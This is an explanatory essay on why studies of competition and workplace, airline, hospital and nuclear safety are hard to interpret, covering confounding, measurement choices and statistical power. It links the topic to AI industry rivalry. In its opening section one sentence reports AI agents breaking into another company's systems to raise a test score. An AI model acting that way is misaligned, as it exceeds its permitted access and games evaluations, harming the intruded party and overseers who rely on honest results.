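# Why studies of competition and safety are hard to interpret and to apply elsewhere

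## What studies of competition and safety try to find out

Economists have asked for decades whether competition, meaning rivalry between sellers for customers, makes businesses more dangerous. They measure competition by the number of rivals a firm faces, the market share of the largest firms, the height of import tariffs, or the date a law opened a market to newcomers. The question became pressing in the United States in the late 1970s, when Congress began to lift government control over prices, routes and entry in air travel, trucking and railways. This economic deregulation can leave safety regulation (the rules, inspections and penalties that aim to prevent harm) in place. For example, an airline may be free to set its own fares but still have to ground an aircraft with a cracked wing. Studies now cover airlines, hospitals, power plants and other industries, and their findings conflict.

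Most people come across this research second-hand, as an example in someone else's argument. Someone cites airlines or hospitals to show that competition harms safety, or that it doesn't, and the listener has to judge how much the example proves. Writers on artificial intelligence often use such examples. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will behave much like earlier technologies, lists garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as industries where companies raced to the bottom on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, argues that drug makers, though they compete hard, seldom race to the bottom, because they face strict approval rules, lawsuits and customers who prefer proven medicines.

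AI companies attract such comparisons because they compete fiercely and have only a short safety record. Some of their leaders say that rivalry worries them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was speaking after AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a test. Nobody can yet count the catastrophes that these people fear most, so people arguing about AI turn to industries that have accident records.

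### The comparison that nobody can observe

Suppose an airline flew against four rivals last year and had three accidents. The effect of competition on its safety is the difference between those three accidents and the number it would have had that year without rivals, given the same weather and airports. In symbols, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the number of accidents with competition and Y(0) is the number without it. We can observe only Y(1) for this airline, because it did have rivals that year.

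Every study therefore substitutes another figure for the missing number, such as one from another airline that has no rivals or from the same airline ten years earlier. Reading this research well depends largely on judging how good the substitute is.

Some examples contain no stand-in for a market without rivals. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares four developers of self-driving cars and observes that the more careful ones did better in the market. It calls the link causal, with good reason in the case of Cruise, which fell behind its competitor Waymo largely because it lost its licence. But Cruise and Waymo competed in the same young market, so their example shows how a market with a watchful regulator treated a careless firm. Comparing the four companies cannot show how careful either would have been without rivals.

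### Three ways to be misled, and one remedy

A confounder is something that changes along with competition and also affects safety. For example, a country might let new ferry companies onto its routes in the same month that it makes radar compulsory. If accidents then fall from 20 to 12 per million crossings, competition may have had no part in the drop. It may even have caused 3 extra accidents per million crossings while the radar prevented 11.

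Selection occurs when firms or patients are sorted into groups by a non-random process. Suppose two hospitals have equally good doctors, and at both, 10% of severe heart patients and 2% of mild ones die. The city hospital has five rivals nearby and treats 600 severe and 400 mild cases, so 68 of its 1,000 patients die. The country hospital has no rivals and treats 200 severe and 800 mild cases, so 36 of its 1,000 patients die. A researcher who compares 6.8% with 3.6% might conclude that competition causes deaths, although the whole gap comes from the mix of patients.

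Reverse causality means that the supposed effect influences the supposed cause. For example, a bus company has a bad crash in March, passengers avoid it, and it ends the year with a loss. Someone who compares companies' profits and crashes for that year will find that poor companies crash more, and may infer that a shortage of money made the buses unsafe, even though the crash caused the shortage.

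Economists often address confounding with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a northern province opens its taxi market and a southern one keeps its market closed. Injuries per million trips fall from 30 to 21 in the north and from 28 to 22 in the south. The north improved by 9 and the south by 6, so the estimated effect of opening the market is the remaining 3. Better brakes and milder winters do not affect this estimate if they helped both provinces equally. The method assumes that the north would also have improved by 6 had its market stayed closed. If the north hired more traffic police that year and the south did not, the extra police are a confounder, because the 3 includes their effect too.

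### Why theory does not settle the direction

A reader might hope that economic theory at least predicts whether competition should help or harm. It offers good arguments for both.

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) makes the pessimistic argument by considering an owner who is willing to pay something to behave ethically. If a competitor cuts its prices by operating in a cheaper but less ethical way, such as employing children, the owner's income falls, and so does the amount he is willing to spend on ethical behavior. Safety is not among Shleifer's five examples, but his reasoning easily extends to it because maintenance and training also cost money.

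Safety also raises problems of its own, which *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) describes for transport. Customers know what a firm charges but can hardly tell how safe it is. A new firm can pose as a careful one, charge accordingly and leave the industry before customers learn the truth. Other new firms are honest but inexperienced. They pay for equipment and training immediately, while the crashes they avoid are spread over many years, and they may underestimate what a crash would cost them. A firm close to bankruptcy can skimp on maintenance because it knows that bankruptcy will shield it from victims' claims.

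Competition can also reward haste. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that speed is worth more to a company in a race, so the company moves money out of careful development whenever spending it elsewhere would speed up its work. Pessimists argue that buyers reward low prices and early launches but cannot see how much care went into a product, so careful firms have to copy careless ones or close.

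The optimistic view is that competition encourages safety, because customers can leave an unsafe seller if it has rivals. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, points out that if passengers and insurers punish airlines with bad records, an airline may have little reason to cut safety spending even when the law allows it. Breakdowns can also cost more in a competitive market. As the economist Catherine Hausman (2014) explains, a nuclear plant that sells its electricity at the market price loses income every day it is shut down, whereas a utility whose regulator sets prices to cover its costs may be less affected.

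Both arguments have defenders in the AI industry, and some people make both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He runs one of the competitors, so he has a stake in this account. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has itself led companies to build better tools for making AI behave as intended. Customers' behavior provides a little evidence too. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company stood up to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen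 as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But a few days of downloads during a news story are weak evidence that customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

Formal models make it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) begins with the traditional model, in which competition has no effect on safety. A firm chooses a level of care, x. Making one unit of the product costs c(x), which rises with care, and each unit does expected harm h(x), which falls with care. The firm pays for the harm, either because courts make it compensate the victims or because well-informed customers deduct the expected harm from what they will pay. It therefore picks the x that minimizes c(x) + h(x), which doesn't depend on how many units it sells or whether it has rivals. But if customers cannot observe safety and the firm owes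 no compensation, it spends nothing on safety.

The result changes when safety requires an investment before production starts, as designing an airbag does. Suppose a redesign costs $1 million and lowers the combined cost of production and harm by $2 per unit. A monopolist that sells 600,000 units would save $1.2 million, so it would invest. If two firms sold 350,000 units each, either would save only $700,000, so neither would invest and the product would be less safe than under the monopoly.

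In the same model, Daughety and Reinganum also vary how easily customers can swap one firm's product for another's. As the products become closer substitutes, safety first falls and then rises, because a safer product then takes sales from rivals. With enough rivals and close enough substitutes, firms can spend more on safety than is best for society. So "more competition" can mean more sellers or more similar products, and the two can have opposite effects on safety. The effect also depends on whether firms may set their own prices.

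Other theorists' conclusions are just as hard to reconcile. Shleifer expects competition to spread bad conduct in the short run but to improve conduct in the long run, by making societies richer and more willing to pay for good conduct. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and of the most ethical suppliers.

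Models of AI companies have not settled whether competition makes firms less safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly dangerous technology now or test it for longer. The advantage of being first can lead both to release too early. Under other conditions, each waits for its rival to discover whether the technology is safe, and the two firms release less than would serve their joint interest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed and less into safety. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a firm might race even when it sees the danger because a catastrophe would strike it whether or not it took part,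 so it may as well try to win.

Each of these conclusions follows from its assumptions. Economists need evidence to tell which assumptions fit a given industry, and much of the evidence they have comes from three cases.

### Three main cases

In 1978 the United States ended most federal control over airline fares and routes but kept its aviation safety rules. Rose describes the fear that safety might then decline along with the rest of the service, because airlines had competed on quality when they could not compete on price.

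In 2006 the National Health Service in England began to offer a choice of hospitals to patients who needed planned treatment. The government set the prices, so hospitals had to attract patients in other ways.

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that sell electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) recounts that some policymakers warned the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management to improve it.

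### Questions to put to any study

The questions below work best in this order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What did the researchers measure as competition, and what did they measure as safety?
2. Did enough accidents happen for the study to detect an effect? A small airline can go years without a crash and still be dangerous.
3. What else changed at the same time, in safety rules, in technology or in trends that had begun long before?
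4. Who chose whom? Sicker patients may seek out certain hospitals, and hospitals may prefer healthier patients.
5. Which firms entered the market, left it or lost money, and did low profits lead to accidents or accidents to low profits?
6. Does the harm in the study resemble the harm at issue? Frequent accidents that everyone can see may reveal little about a rare disaster that builds up out of sight.
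7. Which conditions produced the result, and does the other industry share them? A finding from plants that an inspector can shut down may not hold where there is no inspector.

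## Checking what was measured as competition and as safety

Two recent studies of American companies reached opposite conclusions about whether competition leads firms to break rules. *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (Islam, Loriot and Rahman, 2025) found that firms under intense competition violate workplace safety standards more often and pay higher penalties. *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that firms facing stronger competitive threats commit fewer violations and pay lower penalties. Both teams also examined cuts in import tariffs, which expose domestic firms to foreign rivals, and each team's results supported its own conclusion.

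Anyone who knows of only one of these studies will think the question is more settled than it is. Such studies often conflict because researchers measure several different things as "competition" and "safety."

### Two studies with opposite results

Chen and colleagues studied 8,427 listed US companies from 2000 to 2018, leaving out financial firms and utilities. They took their data on violations from Violation Tracker, a database of federal enforcement cases that omits penalties below $5,000. If the database had no case for a company in a given year, they counted the company as having no violations that year.

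The measure of competition is fluidity, a score that other researchers built from the annual reports of listed companies. It compares the words a company uses to describe its products with recent changes in the words its rivals use. Suppose a headphone maker describes its products as wireless and noise-cancelling. If its rivals start using the same words this year, its fluidity rises because they are moving into its market.

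In the third of the data with the lowest fluidity, 17.0% of companies had at least one violation in a given year, compared with 7.4% in the third with the highest. Part of that gap reflects company size, because larger companies have more sites where something can go wrong. Average assets were $16.2 billion in years with a violation and $1.7 billion in years without one. After adjusting for size, debt, profitability, industry and other factors, Chen and colleagues still found fewer violations where fluidity was higher. They estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in fluidity, a typical difference between companies, is associated with 31.5% lower penalties.

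That percentage is a poor estimate of the difference in dollars. The researchers used the natural logarithm of one plus the penalty. On that scale, going from no fine to a $5,000 fine adds 8.5, while going from $5,000 to $5 million adds only 6.9, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a company paid any fine. Without adjustments, average penalties were only 6% lower in the high-fluidity third than in the low-fluidity third.

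For the tariff test, Chen and colleagues identified 36 large cuts, each at least three times the median cut in its industry. They used difference-in-differences to compare affected and unaffected firms over the three years before and after, and found that penalties fell by about 18.6% more at the affected firms. However, the year-by-year estimates show that, compared with the earliest year, the affected firms' penalties were already about 14% lower, relative to other firms, in the two years before the cut. They were 22% to 30% lower afterwards. The early drop may be due to chance, since the estimates are imprecise. If it was real, about half of the improvement came before the tariff cut increased competition.

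The researchers write that they "remain cautious about making causal claims". An earlier summary of their project, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, called competition "an effective deterrent" and suggested promoting it as a policy tool. People who learn about the study second-hand may well encounter this stronger claim.

Islam and colleagues focused on workplace safety. They treated tariff cuts as shocks, reasoning that a single firm has little control over its industry's tariffs, and concluded that competitive pressure makes violations worse. The size of the effect depended on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by offering distinctive products. Pressure from stock analysts increased the harm, and unions reduced it.

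The two teams' results may conflict because they counted different offences. Chen and colleagues included 66 kinds, from pollution to fraud. Workplace safety cases made up 39.5% of the violations in their data but only 0.7% of the penalties. Cases under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, and related cases made up 1.1% of the violations and 23.7% of the penalties. Their penalty total is therefore a poor measure of safety. But they also looked separately at offences against employees, most of which are workplace safety cases, and found that these were also rarer where fluidity was higher, so the range of offences cannot fully explain the conflict.

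The mix of firms may matter more. Suppose competition adds 4 violations per 100 firms among cost-cutters and removes 2 per 100 among firms with distinctive products. Violations would then rise by 1.6 per 100 firms in a sample with 60% cost-cutters but fall by 0.8 in one with 20%, so two careful teams could publish opposite results about the same economy. The teams may also have used different years, or different rules for which tariff cuts count as large. Running both teams' measures on the same firms and years would show which of these differences matters.

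### What a recorded violation records

A violation enters a database only if a firm breaks a rule and an inspector finds out. The number of recorded violations is therefore the number of breaches multiplied by the share that inspectors find. Competition can change either one, as in this invented example:

| | Breaches | Share found | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before competition increases | 100 | 20% | 20 |
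| Firms become less careful, inspectors find less | 120 | 15% | 18 |
| Firms become more careful, inspectors find more | 80 | 30% | 24 |

In the second row the records improve while the workplaces get worse, and in the third the reverse happens.

Evidence suggests that recorded violations can rise while safety improves. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that when regulators publicized their cases, more employees reported their employers to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations, and fewer injuries. A researcher looking only at violations would have concluded that the press releases made work more dangerous.

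Competition could make detection more or less likely. Workers who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about a missing guard rail, while workers who can easily find another employer may be more willing to report it. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that firms under intense competition more often publicize each other's misconduct. If competition makes detection more likely, the rise that Islam and colleagues found could partly reflect better detection, and the fall that Chen and colleagues found would understate the improvement. If competition makes detection less likely, these biases are reversed.

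Long-term trends in such records are also hard to interpret. In Chen and colleagues' data, the share of companies with a recorded violation rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 17.2% in 2018. But the number of companies in the data fell by half over the same years, so those that remained may simply have been larger and easier for inspectors to notice.

Injuries are a more direct measure of safety, although employers report them and may leave some out. Chen and colleagues checked injury rates for a smaller group of firms up to 2011. Each extra point of fluidity was associated with 0.19 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. This agrees with their result for violations but not with other research on injuries. According to Temple University (2025), Mao used OSHA injury data from 2002 to 2011 and found that competition from Chinese imports raised injury rates in the United States.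 Firms lost revenue and market share and invested less in safety. Heavy drinking also increased, especially among men, which Mao takes as a sign that stress and fear for their jobs made workers less careful.

Even an injury rate can mislead if competition changes which jobs exist. Imagine a company with 500 factory workers, of whom 6 in 100 get hurt each year, and 500 office workers, of whom 1 in 100 does. Its overall rate is 3.5 per 100. If cheap imports force it to cut half the factory jobs, the rate drops to 2.7, even though no remaining job has become safer.

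### Competition over products and competition over prices

Mao's study and the one by Chen and colleagues both used OSHA injury rates for overlapping years, so the choice of safety measure does not easily explain why they disagree. Their measures of competition differ much more. Fluidity rises when rivals change their products to resemble a company's own. Cheaper imports may put a steel-pipe maker under severe pressure without changing any company's product description, and therefore without raising fluidity. Mao also found that imports harmed safety less at firms with more distinctive products, which presumably had less need to match the importers' prices.

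In *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, Chen and Hua (2015), like Daughety and Reinganum, treat more similar products and more rivals as separate kinds of competition. Firms in Chen and Hua's model, however, invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns a firm less. Adding rivals also makes a reputation less valuable, but it reduces the possible savings from skimping on safety too, perhaps because each firm sells fewer units. Adding rivals can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for making firms pay for harm.

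A high fluidity score could also be a sign of collusion rather than competition, because similar products can make it easier to coordinate prices in an industry with only a few large firms. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the most concentrated fifth of their data and got similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

Chen and colleagues' measure of safety spending deserves more doubt. They estimated this spending as the part of each company's selling, general and administrative expenses per employee that its sales and number of employees did not explain. That estimate could also include spending on advertising or lawyers. Mao found that import competition reduced safety investment, whereas Chen and colleagues found higher spending where fluidity was higher, but the two studies may not have measured the same spending.

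### Market concentration and its circularity

Many studies measure competition by how a market's sales are divided among firms. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines as the sum of the squared market shares. For four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of sales, the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many small, equal firms scores close to zero. US competition authorities generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

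Squaring market shares gives extra weight to large firms. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000, while one split 90 to 10 scores 8,200, although customers have two sellers to choose from in both cases.

The result also depends on where the researcher draws the market's borders. Suppose ten cement companies each have a tenth of national sales, but each is the only seller in its region because cement is expensive to haul. Every customer faces a monopoly, yet the national index is 1,000, which suggests plenty of competition. Industry-wide figures, such as those Chen and colleagues used to check their fluidity results, can be misleading for the same reason.

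A deeper problem is that market shares depend partly on quality, which is what the researcher wants to explain. Suppose three hospitals treat 40, 30 and 30 percent of a town's patients, for a concentration index of 3,400. The largest hires better surgeons, fewer of its patients die, and patients switch to it from the other two until the shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent and the index is 4,400. A researcher who compares this town with others may find that concentrated markets have better hospitals and infer that competition is harmful. But this market became more concentrated because patients chose the better hospital, as they are supposed to do when hospitals compete.

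Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the choices patients could make instead of those they did make. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000) did this for English hospitals in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* They drew a line 30 minutes' drive from each hospital, counted the hospitals inside it in proportion to the population, and calculated what share of the people living there could reach more than 20 hospitals. Neither figure changes when patients switch from a bad hospital to a good one. Some circularity can remain because a very good hospital may discourage competitors from entering its market, as Carol Propper notes in Research in Public Policy (2010).

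### Why price rules matter

A study should also report who sets the prices. If the government fixes them, a seller that wants more customers has to offer something other than a lower price, such as better quality or a shorter wait. If sellers set their own prices, they can also attract customers by cutting prices, and pay for the cuts by lowering quality.

Which way they go depends on how strongly buyers respond to price and quality, which economists describe with elasticities. A price elasticity of 2 means that a 1% price cut brings in 2% more customers, and a quality elasticity of 0.2 means that a 1% improvement in quality brings in 0.2% more. In a simple model, a profit-maximizing seller that chooses both its price and its quality spends a share of its revenue on quality equal to the quality elasticity divided by the price elasticity. With these elasticities, the share is 0.2 / 2, or 10%.

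Suppose new rivals arrive and buyers become more responsive to both price and quality. If the price elasticity doubles to 4 and the quality elasticity rises only to 0.3, the share spent on quality falls to 7.5%. If reliable quality ratings come out at the same time and the quality elasticity reaches 0.6, the share rises to 15%. Propper, Burgess and Green similarly argue that competition between hospitals may push quality down where buyers can see prices clearly but have only vague information about quality.

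When prices are fixed, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2010) explain in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, quality should rise with competition, provided the price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient. If the government pays £3,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £2,500, the hospital gains £500 from each extra patient. If the government pays only £2,400, the hospital loses £100 on each and has little reason to attract more. Cooper and colleagues found that under the fixed prices of the 2006 reform, heart-attack deaths fell faster in areas with more competition.

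### The hospital market of the 1990s

England had tried hospital competition before, under different price rules. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets to buy hospital treatment for their patients, and hospitals competed for annual contracts. Officially, a hospital had to charge its average cost, but outsiders could hardly check this for a single specialty, so hospitals could still compete on price. Buyers knew little about quality, and the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

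Propper, Burgess and Green used those figures to compare about 200 hospitals. They counted how many patients aged 50 and over, admitted as emergencies with a heart attack between 1995 and 1998, died in hospital within 30 days. On average 19% did. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the type of hospital and local unemployment, they found higher death rates where hospitals had more competition. The rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of competition than at the 25th. They call the effect small, since it is about a fifth of the typical difference between hospitals. But at the average hospital, which admitted 319 such patients a year, it would mean roughly three more deaths annually.

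A comparison of different hospitals over the same few years cannot rule out that crowded urban areas had higher death rates for reasons other than competition. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, therefore followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999, a period in which the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years and discouraged it after 1997. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. A permanent difference between city and country hospitals would not produce that pattern, so this is considerably better evidence that competition itself did harm.

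The increase in heart-attack deaths is evidence only about heart-attack care. *Competition and quality*, a later version of the research by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, reports that competition also shortened waiting times. Buyers could easily see how long patients waited, but they had little information about how many died. Hospitals therefore had a reason to move money and staff from emergency heart care, which wins few contracts, to planned operations with long queues. A researcher who had measured only waiting times would have called the reform a success. According to the 2003 study, care as a whole may even have improved if hospitals raised the quality of other services enough to outweigh the additional heart-attack deaths.

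## How many accidents a study needs

In the studies of the 1990s, about 60 heart-attack patients a year died at the average English hospital, so researchers comparing 200 hospitals had some 12,000 deaths a year to analyze. Airlines have far fewer accidents, so a study of airlines can miss an effect of competition because too few accidents happened to reveal it.

Suppose one study counts 20 accidents before a market opens and 20 in an equally busy period afterwards, while another counts 2,000 and 2,000. Neither finds a change in accidents, but only the second is good evidence that risk stayed about the same. The first study's 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a 46% fall in risk to an 86% rise. The second study's interval runs from a 6% fall to a 6% rise.

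### How chance produces accident counts

The number of accidents to expect is the accident rate multiplied by exposure, the amount of activity that could go wrong. An airline with a rate of 3 accidents per million departures that makes 500,000 departures should expect 1.5 accidents. It cannot have one and a half accidents, of course. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each whole number k when the expected number is μ:

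P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 1.5, there is a 22% chance of no accidents, a 33% chance of one, a 25% chance of two, and a 19% chance of three or more. The formula fits events that are rare on any one flight and independent of each other.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) applied this model to 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modeled an airline's expected number of accidents in a year as D × exp(Xβ), where D is the number of departures in thousands, X is a list of the airline's characteristics, such as its average flight length and its profit margin the year before, and β is the list of weights that best fits the data. The exponential function keeps the accident rate from going below zero. A weight of −0.05 means raising a characteristic by one unit lowers the accident rate by about 5%.

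Her data cover 726 airline-years, with an average of 1.348 accidents per airline per year, of which 0.165 were fatal. That is roughly 980 accidents in thirty years, about 120 of them fatal. An airline with these average risks would have no accidents in 26% of years and no fatal accidents in 85%. If cutting corners doubled its risk of a fatal accident, it would still have no fatal accidents in 72% of years.

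Small airlines' records are even less informative. Rose reports elsewhere that World Airlines had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, a rate of more than 51 per million departures, while the next-worst airline in her sample had a rate of 12.5. World's rate implies that it had only about 39,000 departures in those five years, so a single accident changed its rate by about 25 per million. With one accident instead of two, it would still have ranked last, but with none it would have tied for first.

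### The power calculation

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually call a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, and they often aim for 80% power.

Consider two periods with equal exposure. The first has m expected accidents and the second has R × m, so R = 1.2 means a 20% rise in risk. The expected gap between the two counts is (R − 1)m. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation of the gap is √((1 + R)m). For 80% power the expected gap has to be 2.8 standard deviations: 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 so that four out of five possible outcomes clear it. Solving for m gives

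m = 7.85 × (1 + R) / (R − 1)²

For a 20% rise, m is 7.85 × 2.2 / 0.04, or about 432 accidents in the first period. For a doubling, it is 7.85 × 3 / 1, or about 24. Small effects need many more accidents because the formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required.

From 1980 to 1986, the airlines in Rose's data had about three accidents per million departures. At that rate, it takes 144 million departures to reach 432 accidents, and the second period needs another 144 million. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, American airlines made 5.5 million departures in 1980 and 6.3 million in 1985. The table assumes 6 million a year for the whole industry. The last column also assumes that 12% of accidents are fatal, the average in Rose's data.

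| Rise in risk | Accidents needed in the first period | Years needed on each side, counting all accidents | Years needed on each side, counting only fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 432 | 24 | 196 |
| 50% | 78 | 4.4 | 36 |
| 100% | 24 | 1.3 | 11 |

A study with ten years on each side of a reform would have about 180 accidents in the first period. It would have a 44% chance of detecting a 20% rise in accidents. The rise would have to be about 32% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A finding that airline accidents did not increase significantly after deregulation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large an increase the data could have revealed.

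Dividing the data makes the estimates even less precise. When Rose analyzed the ten years before and the ten years after deregulation separately, her margins of error doubled and the results became inconclusive. She suspects that earlier researchers found no link between profits and accidents because their samples were too small. One of them, Golbe, used only 11 airlines over two four-year periods.

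Improvements in safety have since made fatal accidents even harder to study. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) counts 23 fatal accidents at American airlines in the 17 years from 2001 to 2017. A study able to detect a doubling of the accident rate would need about that many in its first half alone.

### When nothing has happened yet

Some disasters are so rare that a researcher has none to count. Surgeons have the same problem when they have performed a new operation many times without losing a patient. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is greater than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

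The rule is based on how high the risk can be before a record with no events becomes surprising. If each trial carries a risk p, the chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients therefore cannot exclude a death rate of about 3%.

By the same arithmetic, if 100 reactors run for ten years without a meltdown, the upper limit from those 1,000 reactor-years is 0.003 meltdowns per reactor-year. That is about one meltdown every 3.3 years among the 100 reactors, a rate that ten years without a meltdown cannot rule out. Lowering the limit to one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 300 years with the same 100 reactors.

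Comparing two groups of reactors is harder still. Suppose the risk of a meltdown is 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year in one group and 1 in 10,000 in the other. After 1,000 reactor-years each, there is a 33% chance that neither group has had a meltdown, and their records would then look identical despite the tenfold difference in risk.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits to be cautious may make worse decisions. For example, an old reactor design might have had two meltdowns in 1,000 reactor-years, a rate of 0.002, while a new design has run for 500 reactor-years without any. The new design's upper limit is 0.006. A planner who treats that limit as the actual risk will conclude that the new design is three times as dangerous as the old one, even though it has never had a meltdown.

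The paper recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known. For example, engineers may have estimated the risk at one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years by studying how often pumps, valves and operators fail. If they are as confident in that estimate as they would be after observing one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would lower it to one in 11,000. The new estimate depends almost entirely on the engineers' initial judgement, so anyone who disputes the estimate has to dispute that judgement.

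### Clusters, real and apparent

Chance alone produces streaks of accidents. Three major air crashes occurred in about a month around the end of 2024, and Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, called this "simply a coincidence" in The Daily Beast's *Are U.S. Skies Safe?* If 12 fatal accidents a year occur at random, about one month in every twelve will have three or more. Major crashes are rarer than fatal accidents in general, so three in a month is less likely still. But people only start counting after a bad month catches their attention.

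Accidents that share a cause tend to cluster, which makes counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. A harsh winter may cause several accidents, as may a badly trained maintenance crew that services dozens of aircraft. If the variance is twice the mean, a study needs twice as many accidents, so detecting a 20% rise takes 864 in the first period instead of 432. Researchers who overlook the clustering will too often mistake chance fluctuations for effects.

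In Rose's raw data, the variance is 2.8 times the mean. Much of this excess is presumably because some airlines fly far more than others and because accident rates fell over the thirty years. Her model accounts for both. She tested whether the remaining variance was proportional to the mean, as the Poisson distribution requires, and found no significant departure. But with only 35 airlines, her test could have missed moderate clustering. She also found that an airline with more accidents than expected one year tended to have slightly more than expected the next year, so her margins of error may be a little too narrow.

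Deaths cluster much more than accidents because one crash can kill hundreds of people. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), airliner accidents worldwide fell from 140 in 2024 to 101 in 2025 and fatal accidents fell from 15 to 12, but deaths rose from 271 to 453. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), attributes over 77% of the year's deaths on board to two crashes. A researcher who treats the 453 deaths as separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident, because the deaths came from only 12 accidents.

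### Why weak studies exaggerate

A study with low power can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. Suppose competition truly raises risk by 20%, so that a study would record, on average, 25 accidents before the change and 30 after it. With 55 accidents in all, the result is significant only if the split is at least as uneven as 20 and 35, so a rise would have to be at least 75%. The study has about a 10% chance of a significant result, and any significant rise it reports will be far larger than the true one.

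*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* estimates that significant results from a study with 10% power exaggerate the effect by about 3.5 times on average. It attributes only part of this to leaving out non-significant results, because the same calculation still gives 1.4 times when they are included. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin in which, at 6% power, significant results were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction.

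*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that noise can push a small effect over the threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate then includes the noise. People often conclude, mistakenly, that an effect must be strong if it showed up in so little data.

Low power can also make studies appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose risk rose by 20% in each of 100 similar countries, and a different team in each country ran the study with 55 expected accidents. About 90 teams would report no significant effect, and most of the other ten would report a rise of 60% or more. Someone reviewing their papers might look for differences between the countries to explain the conflict, even though the true effect was the same in all of them.

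### Ways to get more events, and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pool more years, but the industry changes in the meantime. Worldwide, the chance of dying on a flight has been falling by about 7% a year, Barnett says in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. If accident rates fell at that pace, the average rate in one 24-year period would be 82% lower than in the 24 years before it. A 20% effect of competition would be very hard to detect against such a decline.

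Definitions also change. In March 1997 the official American figures for large airlines began to include aircraft with as few as 10 seats, which had been in another category. Accidents rose from 37 in 1996 to 49 in 1997, and departures from 8.2 million to 10.3 million. IATA counts an accident without a death only if the aircraft is a total loss or the damage exceeds the lower of $1 million and 10% of the aircraft's value. It has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify.

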